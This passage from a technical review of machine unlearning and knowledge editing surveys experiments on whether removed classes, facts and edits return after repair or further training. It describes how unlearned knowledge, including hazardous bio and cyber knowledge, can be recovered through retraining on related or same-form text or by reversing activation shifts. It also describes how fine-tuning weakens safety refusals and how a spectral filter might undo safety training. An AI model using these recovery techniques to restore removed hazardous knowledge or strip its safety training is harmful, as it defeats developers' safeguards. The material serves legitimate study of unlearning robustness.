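The unmasked result also qualifies the label explanation. No repair image had the deleted label, but the teacher still gave the deleted class some probability on other images, which may have been enough to preserve the class. Removing the label from the data is a weaker safeguard if the teacher can still assign probability to the deleted class.

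As in the earlier class-deletion tests, a network with zero accuracy on a deleted class can still retain knowledge of it. Vahedifar and colleagues trained the repaired CIFAR-10 network for one epoch on the deleted airplane images, mixed with retained images. Its accuracy on airplanes rose from zero to 91.7%, while the retrained reference stayed at zero. On CIFAR-100, the repaired network stayed at zero like the reference, but the same network without repair reached 89.3%, so there the masked repair seems to have removed something that the edit had left behind.

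### Four repairs after the same edit

Vahedifar and colleagues also applied four repairs to the same edited network. The test simulates a request to delete one person's data. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups, and the network learned to name the group. The researchers then deleted one class from a group and kept the rest, so the group's label stayed in use and there was no label to mask.

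The first repair used the pre-edit network as the teacher. The second used the retrained reference as the teacher, so it is only a diagnostic, since a developer who had the reference would not need to unlearn anything. The third trained on the correct labels with no teacher. Vahedifar and colleagues call the fourth "edit-anchored" but do not give its exact rule. The name suggests it holds the network close to its state just after the edit.

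| Stage or repair | Accuracy on deleted class | Accuracy on retained data | Target recovered | Capability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 75.37% | 82.98% | | |
| After the edit | 34.65% | 78.82% | | |
| Pre-edit teacher | 75.66% | 83.47% | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Retrained teacher | 71.88% | 83.45% | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Labels only | 78.26% | 82.99% | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Edit-anchored | 47.53% | 82.52% | 0.32 | 0.89 |

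Edit-anchored repair restored about a third of the lost target accuracy, while the other three methods restored nearly all of it or more. But all four finished within a percentage point of one another in accuracy on the retained data. After the network had learned two further tasks, accuracy on the deleted class was still only 41.00% with edit-anchored repair, and between 73% and 77% with the others.

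Accuracy on the deleted images recovered almost as far with the retrained teacher as with the pre-edit teacher, even though the retrained teacher could not pass on anything learned from those images. Training on labels alone restored even more accuracy. Replacing or removing the teacher therefore would not have helped a developer in this test. The recovered accuracy must have come from the retained images that shared the deleted class's label, from traces left in the weights, or from both.

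Jasiorski and colleagues' healing method deliberately produces the first of these effects, using substitutes drawn from examples set aside before the original training. The retained members of the group may have acted as substitutes here, although nobody chose them for that purpose.

In a separate set of ten runs, Vahedifar and colleagues report that the retrained reference averaged 56.39% on the deleted class after all five tasks. Of the four scores measured straight after repair, the closest to this is 47.53%, from edit-anchored repair, which is about 9 points lower. The next closest is 71.88%, from repair with the retrained teacher, which is more than 15 points higher.

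In the ten runs, the edit with no repair ended at 29.45%. Repair with the pre-edit teacher ended at 78.76%, 22.4 points above the reference. Edit-anchored repair came closer, at 41.74%, but this was 14.7 points below the reference, so the network did worse on the deleted class than one that had never seen it. A different combination of methods, which used SalUn for the unlearning, came closer still, at 46.58%.

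The reference had a standard deviation of 29 points across runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. If we treat the runs as independent, the 14.7-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points and could easily be due to chance. The 22.4-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so the evidence that ordinary repair brought back too much is somewhat stronger.

### What average accuracy can miss

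Vahedifar and colleagues also used a membership audit, which tests whether an unlearned network still responds to each deleted image as one it trained on. They trained 16 extra "shadow" networks, including each deleted image in the training data of half of them, and applied the unlearning method to all 16. For each image, they recorded how confident the networks in each half were. The audit then gives the unlearned network and the retrained reference each a membership score, based on which half it resembles more. The result is the probability that the unlearned network scores higher than the reference. At 50% the audit cannot distinguish the two, and at 100% it always can.

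The paper's main text uses this audit to argue that accuracy is a poor guide to forgetting. In a test that deleted individual CIFAR-100 images, the retrained reference recognised 69.5% of them, SalUn 74.8%, and Vahedifar and colleagues' own method 95.6%. But SalUn scored 89% on the audit and their method 55%, so SalUn's network seemed much easier to identify even though its accuracy was closer to the reference's.

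The appendix reports that some of the earlier audits used incompatible settings, and repeats them under a single procedure. The score for the paper's own method then rises to 76.5%, against 81.8% for the original network with nothing deleted. So the method reduced the trace only modestly, which fits its high accuracy on the deleted images. The appendix gives no corrected score for SalUn, so the paper no longer shows which of the two methods leaves the smaller trace.

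After whole-class deletion on CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network had zero accuracy on the deleted class, but the corrected audit scored 73.3%.

The audit also separates repairs that accuracy cannot. Vahedifar and colleagues repeated the four-way comparison with a whole class deleted and masked, and accuracy on that class was zero after every repair:

| Repair | Audit score, whole class deleted | Audit score, class within a group deleted |
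|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 83.6% | 60.4% |
| After the edit | 62.1% | 48.1% |
| Pre-edit teacher | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Retrained teacher | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| Labels only | 59.3% | 60.9% |
| Edit-anchored | 56.6% | 54.1% |

When a whole class was deleted, repair with a masked pre-edit teacher did no worse than repair with a teacher that had never seen the class. Both brought the score close to 50%, while training on labels alone left it near 59%. When a class was deleted from within a group, the edit itself brought the score to about 48%, and three of the four repairs returned it to its level before the edit. Edit-anchored repair raised it least, and its score was 50.5% by the end of the later tasks. Scores after the edit varied by about 5 points between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

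A pre-edit teacher can still pass on some of what was removed when there is no whole class to mask. Vahedifar and colleagues compared it with the retrained teacher in eight further tests that deleted individual images or part of a class. In six, the audit scores differed by at most two points. In the other two, which deleted individual images from ResNet-18, the retrained teacher gave lower scores than the pre-edit one (70.3% against 78.6% on CIFAR-10, and 80.1% against 84.2% on CIFAR-100). These are single runs, but they suggest that the teacher contributes less to the return of removed behaviour than the retained data and the weights do.

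### Repair without training

A repair can also change the weights directly, with no data or teacher. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) presents such a method for language models that lost other abilities during fine-tuning on a new task. This fine-tuning isn't meant to remove anything, but the repair still has to undo the collateral damage and keep the intended change, as it does after an edit.

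The method compares the model's weights before and after fine-tuning and treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the old matrix from the new one to get the change, Δ.
2. Split Δ into a sum of simple patterns by singular value decomposition. Each pattern has a size, called its singular value.
3. Discard every pattern below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median singular value.
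4. Add the remaining patterns to the old matrix.

The threshold comes from random matrix theory. If Δ were an *n* × *n* matrix of pure noise with standard deviation σ, almost all its singular values would be below 2σ√*n* for large *n*. Patterns with singular values well above that limit are unlikely to be noise. Abro and Tahir cut at about 2.31σ√*n*, which minimises the expected error in recovering a simple signal from noise. They estimate σ from the median singular value. They argue that the large patterns carry the new task, while the small ones come from many noisy training steps and cause much of the damage.

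The filter was tested on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on seven tasks and measured on nine other abilities, which gave 126 comparisons. Fine-tuning lowered the score by at least 3 points in 30 of them, raised it by at least 3 in 55 and changed it by less than 3 in 41. An average over all nine abilities would have hidden the worst losses. For example, after fine-tuning on medical questions, Qwen's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. The filter brought it back up to roughly 82%, reversing about 88% of the loss.

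Abro and Tahir score a repair in four ways, because a method that restored the old weights would reverse all the damage but lose everything the model had gained. *Healing*, or the recovered fraction, is the share of the damage that the repair reverses. *Preservation* is the share of the incidental gains that survive. *Non-damage* is the share of unaffected abilities that end up no more than 3 points below their original level. *Task retention* compares accuracy on the new task before and after repair.

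| Repair | Healing | Preservation | Non-damage | Task retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter | 80.9% | 73.1% | 85.4% | 97.3% |
| Blending old and new weights (WiSE-FT) | 76.3% | 55.8% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| Undoing most individual weight changes (FAPM) | 86.9% | −6.2% | 97.6% | 77.8% |

Preservation equals 1 minus the recovered fraction, calculated on the abilities that fine-tuning improved. The filter therefore reversed 81% of the damage and 27% of the gains, while blending reversed 76% of the damage and 44% of the gains. FAPM reversed the most damage, but it also reversed all of the gains. For an edit meant to remove something, the same measure applies to the fall in the target score, and a good repair would reverse as little of that fall as possible.

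On a measure that combined the new task with the other abilities, the filter beat blending on six of seven tasks for Qwen, but for Llama blending won on four of seven and tied on two.

Abro and Tahir did not test the filter on edits that remove a target. It should help with those only if the removal is in a few large patterns and the collateral damage is in many small ones. The filter would do nothing to an edit made with the fact-editing formula described earlier, because that edit adds a single pattern to the weight matrix. The median singular value of the change is therefore zero, so the threshold is zero and the filter keeps everything. The side effects on other subjects come from the same pattern as the new fact, so no filter of this kind could separate them.

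### When the return is welcome

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. Abro and Tahir checked whether their filter would restore it, although the filter uses no data about safety. They fine-tuned each model on three tasks and measured how often it refused harmful requests. Refusals fell in four of the six cases:

| Model and fine-tuning task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the filter | Recovered fraction |
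|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pronoun puzzles | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% | 0.90 |
| Llama, pronoun puzzles | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 0.68 |
| Llama, selecting answers from text | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 1.00 |
| Llama, medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 0.59 |

A second test scored how harmful the models' answers were. Llama regained less of its safety by this measure. The filter reversed about half of the increase in harmfulness that followed fine-tuning on pronoun puzzles or medical questions.

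The filter also moved the models' refusals of harmless requests back towards their earlier rates. In all three Llama cases, fine-tuning had reduced these refusals, and the filter brought some of them back, which a developer might not want. Training Qwen to select answers from text had raised its refusals from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the filter cut them to 4.0%.

Qwen fine-tuned on medical questions is an exception. It refused 95.0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 99.5% after it, but only 91.5% after the filter. Its answers after filtering were also slightly more harmful than at either earlier stage. Removing small patterns from the weight change can therefore produce behaviour that neither the original nor the fine-tuned model had.

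The filter uses no data, so the returning refusals are a case of reversion, which the developer welcomes. If a developer used the same filter after safety training, with the model from before that training as the starting point, it might also bring back some of the behaviour that the training had suppressed. Abro and Tahir started from models that had already been through safety training, so they did not test this.

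## Language models trained further after unlearning

Retraining a language model to serve as a reference is rarely practical, so most studies train the unlearned model further and check whether the removed facts come back. Whether they do depends heavily on how close the new data are to those facts. Training on other forgotten facts is less like an ordinary repair pass than training on retained data or general text, but it gives a better idea of how much of the removed knowledge is still in the weights.

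### Other facts from the forget set

Two papers from 2024 raised the question for language models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had the year been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights, and a complete removal would erase that difference. If *Y* is the answer, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method, the condition is

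*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by experiment. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year *Pac-Man* came out. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, retrained the model on some and tested it on the rest. If the model recovered any of the facts it wasn't retrained on, they would have to come from information left in the weights.

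The experiments used Llama 3 8B, typically with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The three unlearning methods were representation misdirection, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The chosen settings lowered the model's accuracy on retained questions by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought accuracy on the test questions close to its original level with all three methods. The unlearned models then scored at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

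That 88% is the retrained model's score divided by the original's, which is higher than the fraction of knowledge recovered because guessing on the four-option questions gives 25%. If the original scored 60%, a model that had recovered nothing would still have a ratio of 42%, and a ratio of 88% would mean that the model had recovered about 79% of the original's score above guessing. Deeb and Roger also reported the best result across several learning rates and six epochs, which suits a search for hidden knowledge but may overstate what a single repair pass would restore.

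In one of these experiments, Deeb and Roger sorted facts from the MMLU exam into ten categories and had a model unlearn five of them. Retraining the model on four of those five restored facts from the fifth. They did not retrain on the other five categories, which were the retain set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a later paper, says that fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry restored unlearned business facts, but the model had unlearned the chemistry facts too. The result therefore shows that reversing part of an unlearning edit can reverse the rest, not that training on retained subjects would do the same.

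Results differed for facts learned in a separate fine-tuning stage. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people, then made it unlearn them. When they used gradient difference or training on wrong answers for the unlearning, retraining on some of the birth years restored few of the others, with ratios below 35%. A model that had never learned any of the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so little or nothing may have returned. The ratio was still high after representation misdirection. An earlier version of the paper reported that the birth years came back, but its data accidentally listed some names twice with different years.

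A model could score low after retraining and still contain the facts, if each one is hidden in a different place. To check whether their test would detect facts hidden this way, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained the birthdays. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and unlearned some of the birthdays by training the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from about 98% to 35%, while accuracy on those meant to be kept was 82%. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%, a recovered fraction of about 0.76.

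In the other 2024 paper, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues ran one experiment on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn ten of the authors. They then retrained it on some of the forgotten material, leaving out every mention of one book by each author, and checked whether it could name the missing books. In a similar experiment, they made Llama-2-7b unlearn material about Harry Potter and retrained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger.

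In both experiments, the missing names came back in more than 70% of tests after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. More retraining did not always raise the recovery rate, and on TOFU the rate fell after about 40 steps.

### Text on a related topic

A developer who has removed dangerous knowledge may still want the model to know the surrounding science, and may include it in the repair data. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this case by unlearning knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks, then training the models on general background from public articles. They first checked that this background did not directly answer the test questions. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

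The results for Zephyr-7B, with the unlearning done through a small set of added weights, were:

| Unlearning method | Original | After unlearning | After training on related text | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 0.85 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 | 0.83 |

Negative preference optimisation is related to gradient ascent but more stable. When gradient ascent changed all the weights instead, the score still rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

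These scores probably overstate how much knowledge came back. The unlearned models often wrote garbled text, so part of the rise may come from restored fluency. The main comparison also lacks a model that never had the knowledge but received the same background text.

Hu and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler setting. They trained Llama-2-7b to memorise lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced that pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had originally appeared seven times, it came back in 8% of tests after 7 steps of retraining, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When it had appeared three times, it came back in 23% of tests after 17 steps, and when it had appeared only once, it never came back. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them.

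They also varied the retraining text:

| Retraining text | How often "Anthony Mark" returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No retraining | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that related text restores more, but the form of the text seems to have mattered as well as its subject. The Japanese text contained the key name and restored no more than gibberish did, while the women's names contained neither half of the pair and restored twice as much.

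*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, compared retraining texts of high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten material and found that the more relevant texts restored more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes this result. The texts differed in length, and *BLUR* trained on each for one epoch, so longer texts gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking depended on when it was measured. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* gave every text the same number of steps and took the highest score for each, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

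The rerun measured how closely the wording of an answer matched the original model's. A model that had stopped writing normally could score higher just by becoming fluent again, even if the facts in its answers were wrong. This may explain why meaningless filler did so well.

### Text with the same sentence form

*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, published in February 2026, argues that shared sentence form matters more than shared topic. The researchers unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama-2-7b-chat, using gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or SCRUB. The target was the full name of each author, which the test questions ask for by giving a birthplace and date of birth. They then compared two sets of retraining data:

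- **Same topic:** all the other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born.
- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

They measured the similarity of form between two sentences as 1 − *d*/*m*, where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and *m* is the length of the longer one. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

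With all three methods, retraining on the same-form questions restored more of the forgotten names than retraining on the same-topic questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form questions restored names within a few updates, while the same-topic questions restored none, however long the retraining lasted. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but the same-form questions restored them completely.

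The same-form questions came from the retain set, while the same-topic questions came from the forget set and many of them contained the names the model had to produce. So in this experiment, ordinary retained data restored more of the target than other forgotten facts about the same people did. Something similar could happen when a developer removes a few records from a database and repairs the model on the remaining ones, because the records all have the same layout.

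To explain the result, the researchers compared the gradients each set produced in the unlearned model. The average gradient of the same-form set was much closer in direction to that of the target questions, as the tangent-kernel account would predict. The model's internal activity on the same-form set was also more similar to its activity on the target questions.

They also divided each answer into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is…") and the name itself. As unlearning continued, the model's error rose faster on the stock phrasing than on the name, so unlearning had mostly suppressed a way of answering. Training on retained questions with the same phrasing restored that way of answering, which also brought back the names.

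As a remedy, the researchers used GPT-4o to reword the forget-set questions in many different forms before unlearning, which lowered their similarity to the same-form set from 0.45 to 0.22. Unlearning then raised the error on names and stock phrasing about equally. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, same-form retraining restored no names. The model also forgot in fewer steps and lost less of what it was meant to keep. On retained authors, its average score across three measures was 0.31, versus 0.16 after unlearning with the original wording.

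The evidence is strongest for TOFU, where the questions follow rigid templates. The researchers also use sentence form to explain the *BLUR* results, but all the texts there have similarity scores between 0.18 and 0.23. "Lorem ipsum" filler scores 0.18, so most of each score probably reflects the similarity that any two passages in the same alphabet would have.

Other results suggest that rewording alone does not prevent removed facts from returning. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts using plain statements in several wordings and retrained on multiple-choice questions, yet most of the pretrained facts returned. However, the retraining and test questions shared a format, and the retraining facts came from the forget set.

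### The retain set

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an ordinary repair pass in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They trained models to unlearn facts picked up in pretraining, 25 on each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They then fine-tuned the models on the same retain set they had used during unlearning.

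This retain set should have been risky if topic or sentence form alone decided the outcome, because it included questions about closely related subjects, such as the shuttle Challenger's earlier flights, and questions that copied the form of the forgotten ones. For example, it matched a forgotten question about how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart with one about Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres. The fine-tuning was also thorough, continuing until every model answered more than 90% of the retained training questions correctly.

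The test was strict. A fact counted as known if the model revealed it in answer to any of many questions, including reworded ones, reversed ones and ones that only hinted at the topic. By this measure, the original Llama model knew 95% of the facts and the original Ministral model 88%. Peleg and colleagues report these results after fine-tuning on the retain set, for their own method, JensUn++, and an earlier one, JensUn:

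| Model | Facts known, JensUn | Facts known, JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18% | 11% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 45% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20% | 12% |

JensUn was the second-best method on Ministral, so the three methods ranked below it, including gradient difference and negative preference optimisation, ended with at least 45% of the facts known.

Before the fine-tuning, models unlearned with JensUn++ retained between 0% and 10% of the facts. The fine-tuning therefore raised the share by at least 13 percentage points on Ministral. On Llama and Qwen, the rise could have been as small as a point or two or as large as about 12 points. In every case, most of the facts did not return, unlike the names in the TOFU experiment.

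The difference may lie in how the unlearning worked. JensUn++ trains the model to refuse forgotten questions while matching the original model's output probabilities on retained ones. It pairs each forgotten question with a retained one of the same type, so the model has to learn which facts to withhold and cannot just avoid a type of question. Later training on the retained questions would then have less to restore. Peleg and colleagues did not test this explanation by leaving out the same-type retained questions and repeating the repair. Training on retained data during unlearning does not by itself prevent recovery, because SCRUB also does this and the TOFU names still came back.

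Models that score the same after unlearning can recover very different amounts of the removed knowledge when fine-tuned, depending on details of the unlearning. In a test on the Challenger facts with Llama, the standard JensUn++ model scored 0% before fine-tuning and 16% afterwards. A version that did not balance the training signals from the forget and retain sets also started at 0% but rose to 44%. Another version, which left out the word "Unfortunately" at the start of its refusals, rose from 8% to 48%.

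Peleg and colleagues also unlearned the four topics one after another, so that each later round of training could have revived the earlier topics. These are the shares of facts the models still knew at the end, averaged over all four topics, with their accuracy on retained questions:

| Method | Llama, forgotten facts | Llama, retained questions | Ministral, forgotten facts | Ministral, retained questions |
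|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 53.2% | 88% | 53.1% |
| Gradient difference | 38% | 47.4% | 6% | 39.9% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 29% | 43.3% | 36% | 41.4% |
| PDU | 33% | 51.8% | 15% | 42.2% |
| JensUn | 14% | 50.0% | 4% | 47.9% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 51.6% | 3% | 50.1% |

PDU treats unlearning as forgetting subject to a limit on collateral damage. With JensUn++ on Llama, the share of known facts after the fourth round was still 0% for the first three topics and 12% for the most recent one. For the other methods, the averages could reflect facts that came back or facts that were never removed. JensUn++ also reduced accuracy on retained questions only slightly, so a developer would have less reason to run a repair pass.

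The strict test is important for judging whether removed facts have later returned. Peleg and colleagues used representation misdirection on Llama with a simpler training set, after which direct questions recovered only 4% of the Challenger facts. Adding reversed and indirect questions recovered all of them. A developer who asked only direct questions before the repair and broader ones afterwards would wrongly conclude that the repair had brought the facts back.

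### Unrelated text

Repair data may also be unrelated to the target. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared training on 1,000 general instructions with training on a small part of the forget set. One test used a forget set of 40 TOFU questions about two authors. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct wording it contained. The original Llama-3.2-3B model scored 90.4.

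| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After training on a tenth of the forget set | After training on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19.5 | 48.7 (0.41) | 23.4 (0.05) |
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 (0.37) | 21.0 (0.02) |
| Direct preference optimisation | 19.6 | 87.4 (0.96) | 26.6 (0.10) |
| Representation misdirection | 14.0 | 88.0 (0.97) | 20.3 (0.08) |
| KLUE | 18.7 | 43.7 (0.35) | 22.2 (0.05) |
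| SSIUU | 17.8 | 31.8 (0.19) | 21.1 (0.05) |

The figures in brackets are recovered fractions, which are approximate because the forget-set column excludes the questions used for retraining. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer, and KLUE changes only a small group of neurons. Yang and colleagues propose the third method, SSIUU.

Training on four forgotten questions restored the answers to most of the others after two of the unlearning methods, while training on 1,000 general instructions restored at most a tenth of the lost score. Even that small gain may not be recovered knowledge. After representation misdirection, the score rose from 14.0 to 20.3, but an answer taken from a different question scores 19.7 on average, so the model may only have gone back to giving fluent wrong answers.

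Yang and colleagues' second test, FaithUn, uses real facts about celebrities, with three options per question. They counted only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, so scores before retraining were zero, but a model that guessed afresh would get about 33%. After training on general instructions, models unlearned with the six existing methods scored between 14% and 33% on Llama and between 18% and 64% on Qwen2.5-3B. Only two of these twelve scores are above the level expected from guessing, and one of those is only 36%, though Yang and colleagues treat all twelve as recovered knowledge.

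The clear exception is gradient ascent on Qwen, at 64%. That edit had also reduced accuracy on retained questions from 75% to 36%, which is close to guessing. The model had apparently lost much of its ability to answer any question of this kind, and general instruction training may have restored it. However, the forget set has only about 33 questions.

Training on unrelated text can bring back some of what was unlearned, as happened with gibberish in the name experiment and "Lorem ipsum" text in the *BLUR* rerun. How much returns depends on the damage done by the edit. If the edit has disrupted the model's ability to answer in general, almost any training that restores that ability may also bring back forgotten answers. Unrelated text seems to restore little when the model still answers normally.

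### Hidden or deleted

Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for knowledge that unlearning had hidden. They multiplied each neuron's activity, *h*, by the gradient of the probability *P* of the correct answer:

influence = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*

A positive result means the neuron supports the correct answer, and a negative result means it opposes that answer. If unlearning deletes a fact, the support should shrink. With most of the methods the researchers tested, the support shrank less than the opposition grew. They call the neurons that take on this opposing role "spurious unlearning neurons", and argue that the knowledge returns when later training disrupts these neurons.

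A second measurement, of the model's preference between the correct answer and a random wrong one at each layer, supports the same conclusion. A model with no knowledge should prefer the correct answer half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model preferred it only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. To be wrong that consistently, the model must still carry information about which answer is correct.

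SSIUU is gradient difference with an added penalty that discourages neurons from becoming more opposed to the correct answer. If opposing neurons make forgotten facts easy to recover, fewer facts should return with the penalty. After Yang and colleagues retrained on a tenth of the FaithUn forget set, Llama scored 48% on the remaining questions when it had been unlearned with gradient difference and 15% with SSIUU. Qwen scored 28% and 5%. After retraining on three-tenths of the set, the SSIUU version of Llama still scored only 14%, but the Qwen version scored 29%. The results support the explanation, though the influence scores depend on one method of measuring what a neuron contributes.

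Evidence is mixed on whether refusal training is especially likely to hide knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that methods which teach refusals were far more vulnerable to same-form retraining than other unlearning methods. The TOFU results for direct preference optimisation are consistent with this. On FaithUn with Llama, however, less knowledge returned after direct preference optimisation than after gradient ascent. JensUn++, which also teaches refusals, was the most resistant to retraining in its own paper's comparison.

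Some of the strongest evidence that models keep hidden knowledge after unlearning involves no retraining. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated the TOFU benchmark from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught models the facts in one language, applied unlearning in the same language or another, and tested the models in all five. Unlearning mainly changed the later layers, which turn a representation shared across languages into words. It left the early layers, which hold that shared representation, largely intact.

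Xiang and colleagues then measured the average shift that unlearning had caused in each model's internal activity and reversed it as the model answered. This recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B, and it worked across languages. The weights did not change, so the models could not have relearned anything. A single average shift is too simple to contain the separate answers to many questions, so most of the recovered facts must still have been in the weights. The models had learned these facts during fine-tuning, and the main unlearning method trained them to refuse, so the percentages may not apply to pretrained knowledge or other unlearning methods.

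The experiment also shows that a fact can survive an edit without any repair. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in German scored 90 on German questions. Unlearning them in German lowered the score by 86 points, but unlearning them in English lowered it by only 41. A developer who removes a fact in English therefore has to test for it in other languages both before and after the repair.

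## Language models trained further after a fact is edited

Unlearning tries to leave a model without an answer, whereas a knowledge edit replaces the old answer, which is the edit's target, with a new one. After further training, the model may keep the new answer, go back to the old one or give a third. The result counts as target return only if the model gives the old answer more often, but most studies measure only how often it keeps the new one.

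### How an edit replaces an answer

The fact-editing formula given earlier changes a weight matrix so that a subject's vector retrieves a new answer. ROME, an early editing method, makes this kind of change to one layer to edit one fact. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that other stored facts do not use, much like the orthogonal edit in the linear theory.

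The restriction can prevent a lot of collateral damage. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of editing medical facts, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible of four continuations. Fifty sequential MEMIT edits cut its score from 79.2% to 26.2%, close to guessing, while fifty AlphaEdit edits cut it only to 78.8%. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link such collapses to the dominant singular directions of the weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt.

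A developer would want to repair a model this damaged. The main studies that fine-tuned edited models did so to teach them new tasks, not to repair them, but most of their training data, like repair data, was unrelated to the edited facts.

### How many edits survive

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared 254 combinations of model, edit and fine-tuning. They edited between 100 and 10,000 facts in GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. Then they fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Some runs updated all the weights, while others used LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains small additions to them, or its variant DoRA.

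These are success rates for 1,000 edits to facts from the zsRE dataset, with fine-tuning on common-sense questions. An edit succeeds if the new answer is the model's most probable one.

| Edit method and model | After the edit | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
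| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

Full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of AlphaEdit's zsRE edits on Llama 2 from 93.23% to 24.36%. LoRA reduced it to 50.45%, which Cheng and colleagues describe as the largest fall, although it is the largest only among the LoRA results on zsRE. Averaged across both editing methods and all three numbers of edits, full fine-tuning removed 74% of the success rate on Llama 2 and less than 5% on GPT-J.

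In a few cases, fine-tuning improved the edits. Success for MEMIT on GPT2-XL rose by 3.37 points after full fine-tuning, although the training data had nothing to do with the edited facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can interfere with one another, so erasing one can let another work. For example, one edited model should have given English as the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue but answered "United States". After fine-tuning, it answered "English". The new answers that appeared after fine-tuning tended to be common words, so a general shift towards common answers could also explain some of them.

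Training on HotpotQA lowered edit success more than training on the common-sense questions in five of six comparisons. In GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, success after DoRA training was 75.56% with HotpotQA and 89.87% with the common-sense questions. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training data rich in facts disturbs edits more.

They also report the share of successful edits that later failed, but these figures are inconsistent with the success rates. For 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J from the CounterFact dataset, they report that 22.39% of successful edits failed after LoRA fine-tuning. The success rate before fine-tuning was 99.10%, so almost no failed edits were left that could have started working and offset the losses. The rate should have fallen by at least 21 percentage points, but it fell by 4.76. The general decline in edit success is much better supported than any count of individual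 losses.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits were fragile

After 100 edits to Llama 2, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered MEMIT's success rate by 9.73 points and AlphaEdit's by 35.37. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to AlphaEdit storing its changes in directions that existing knowledge does not use. Fine-tuning can write new information in those directions without increasing its training error, and this may overwrite the edits.

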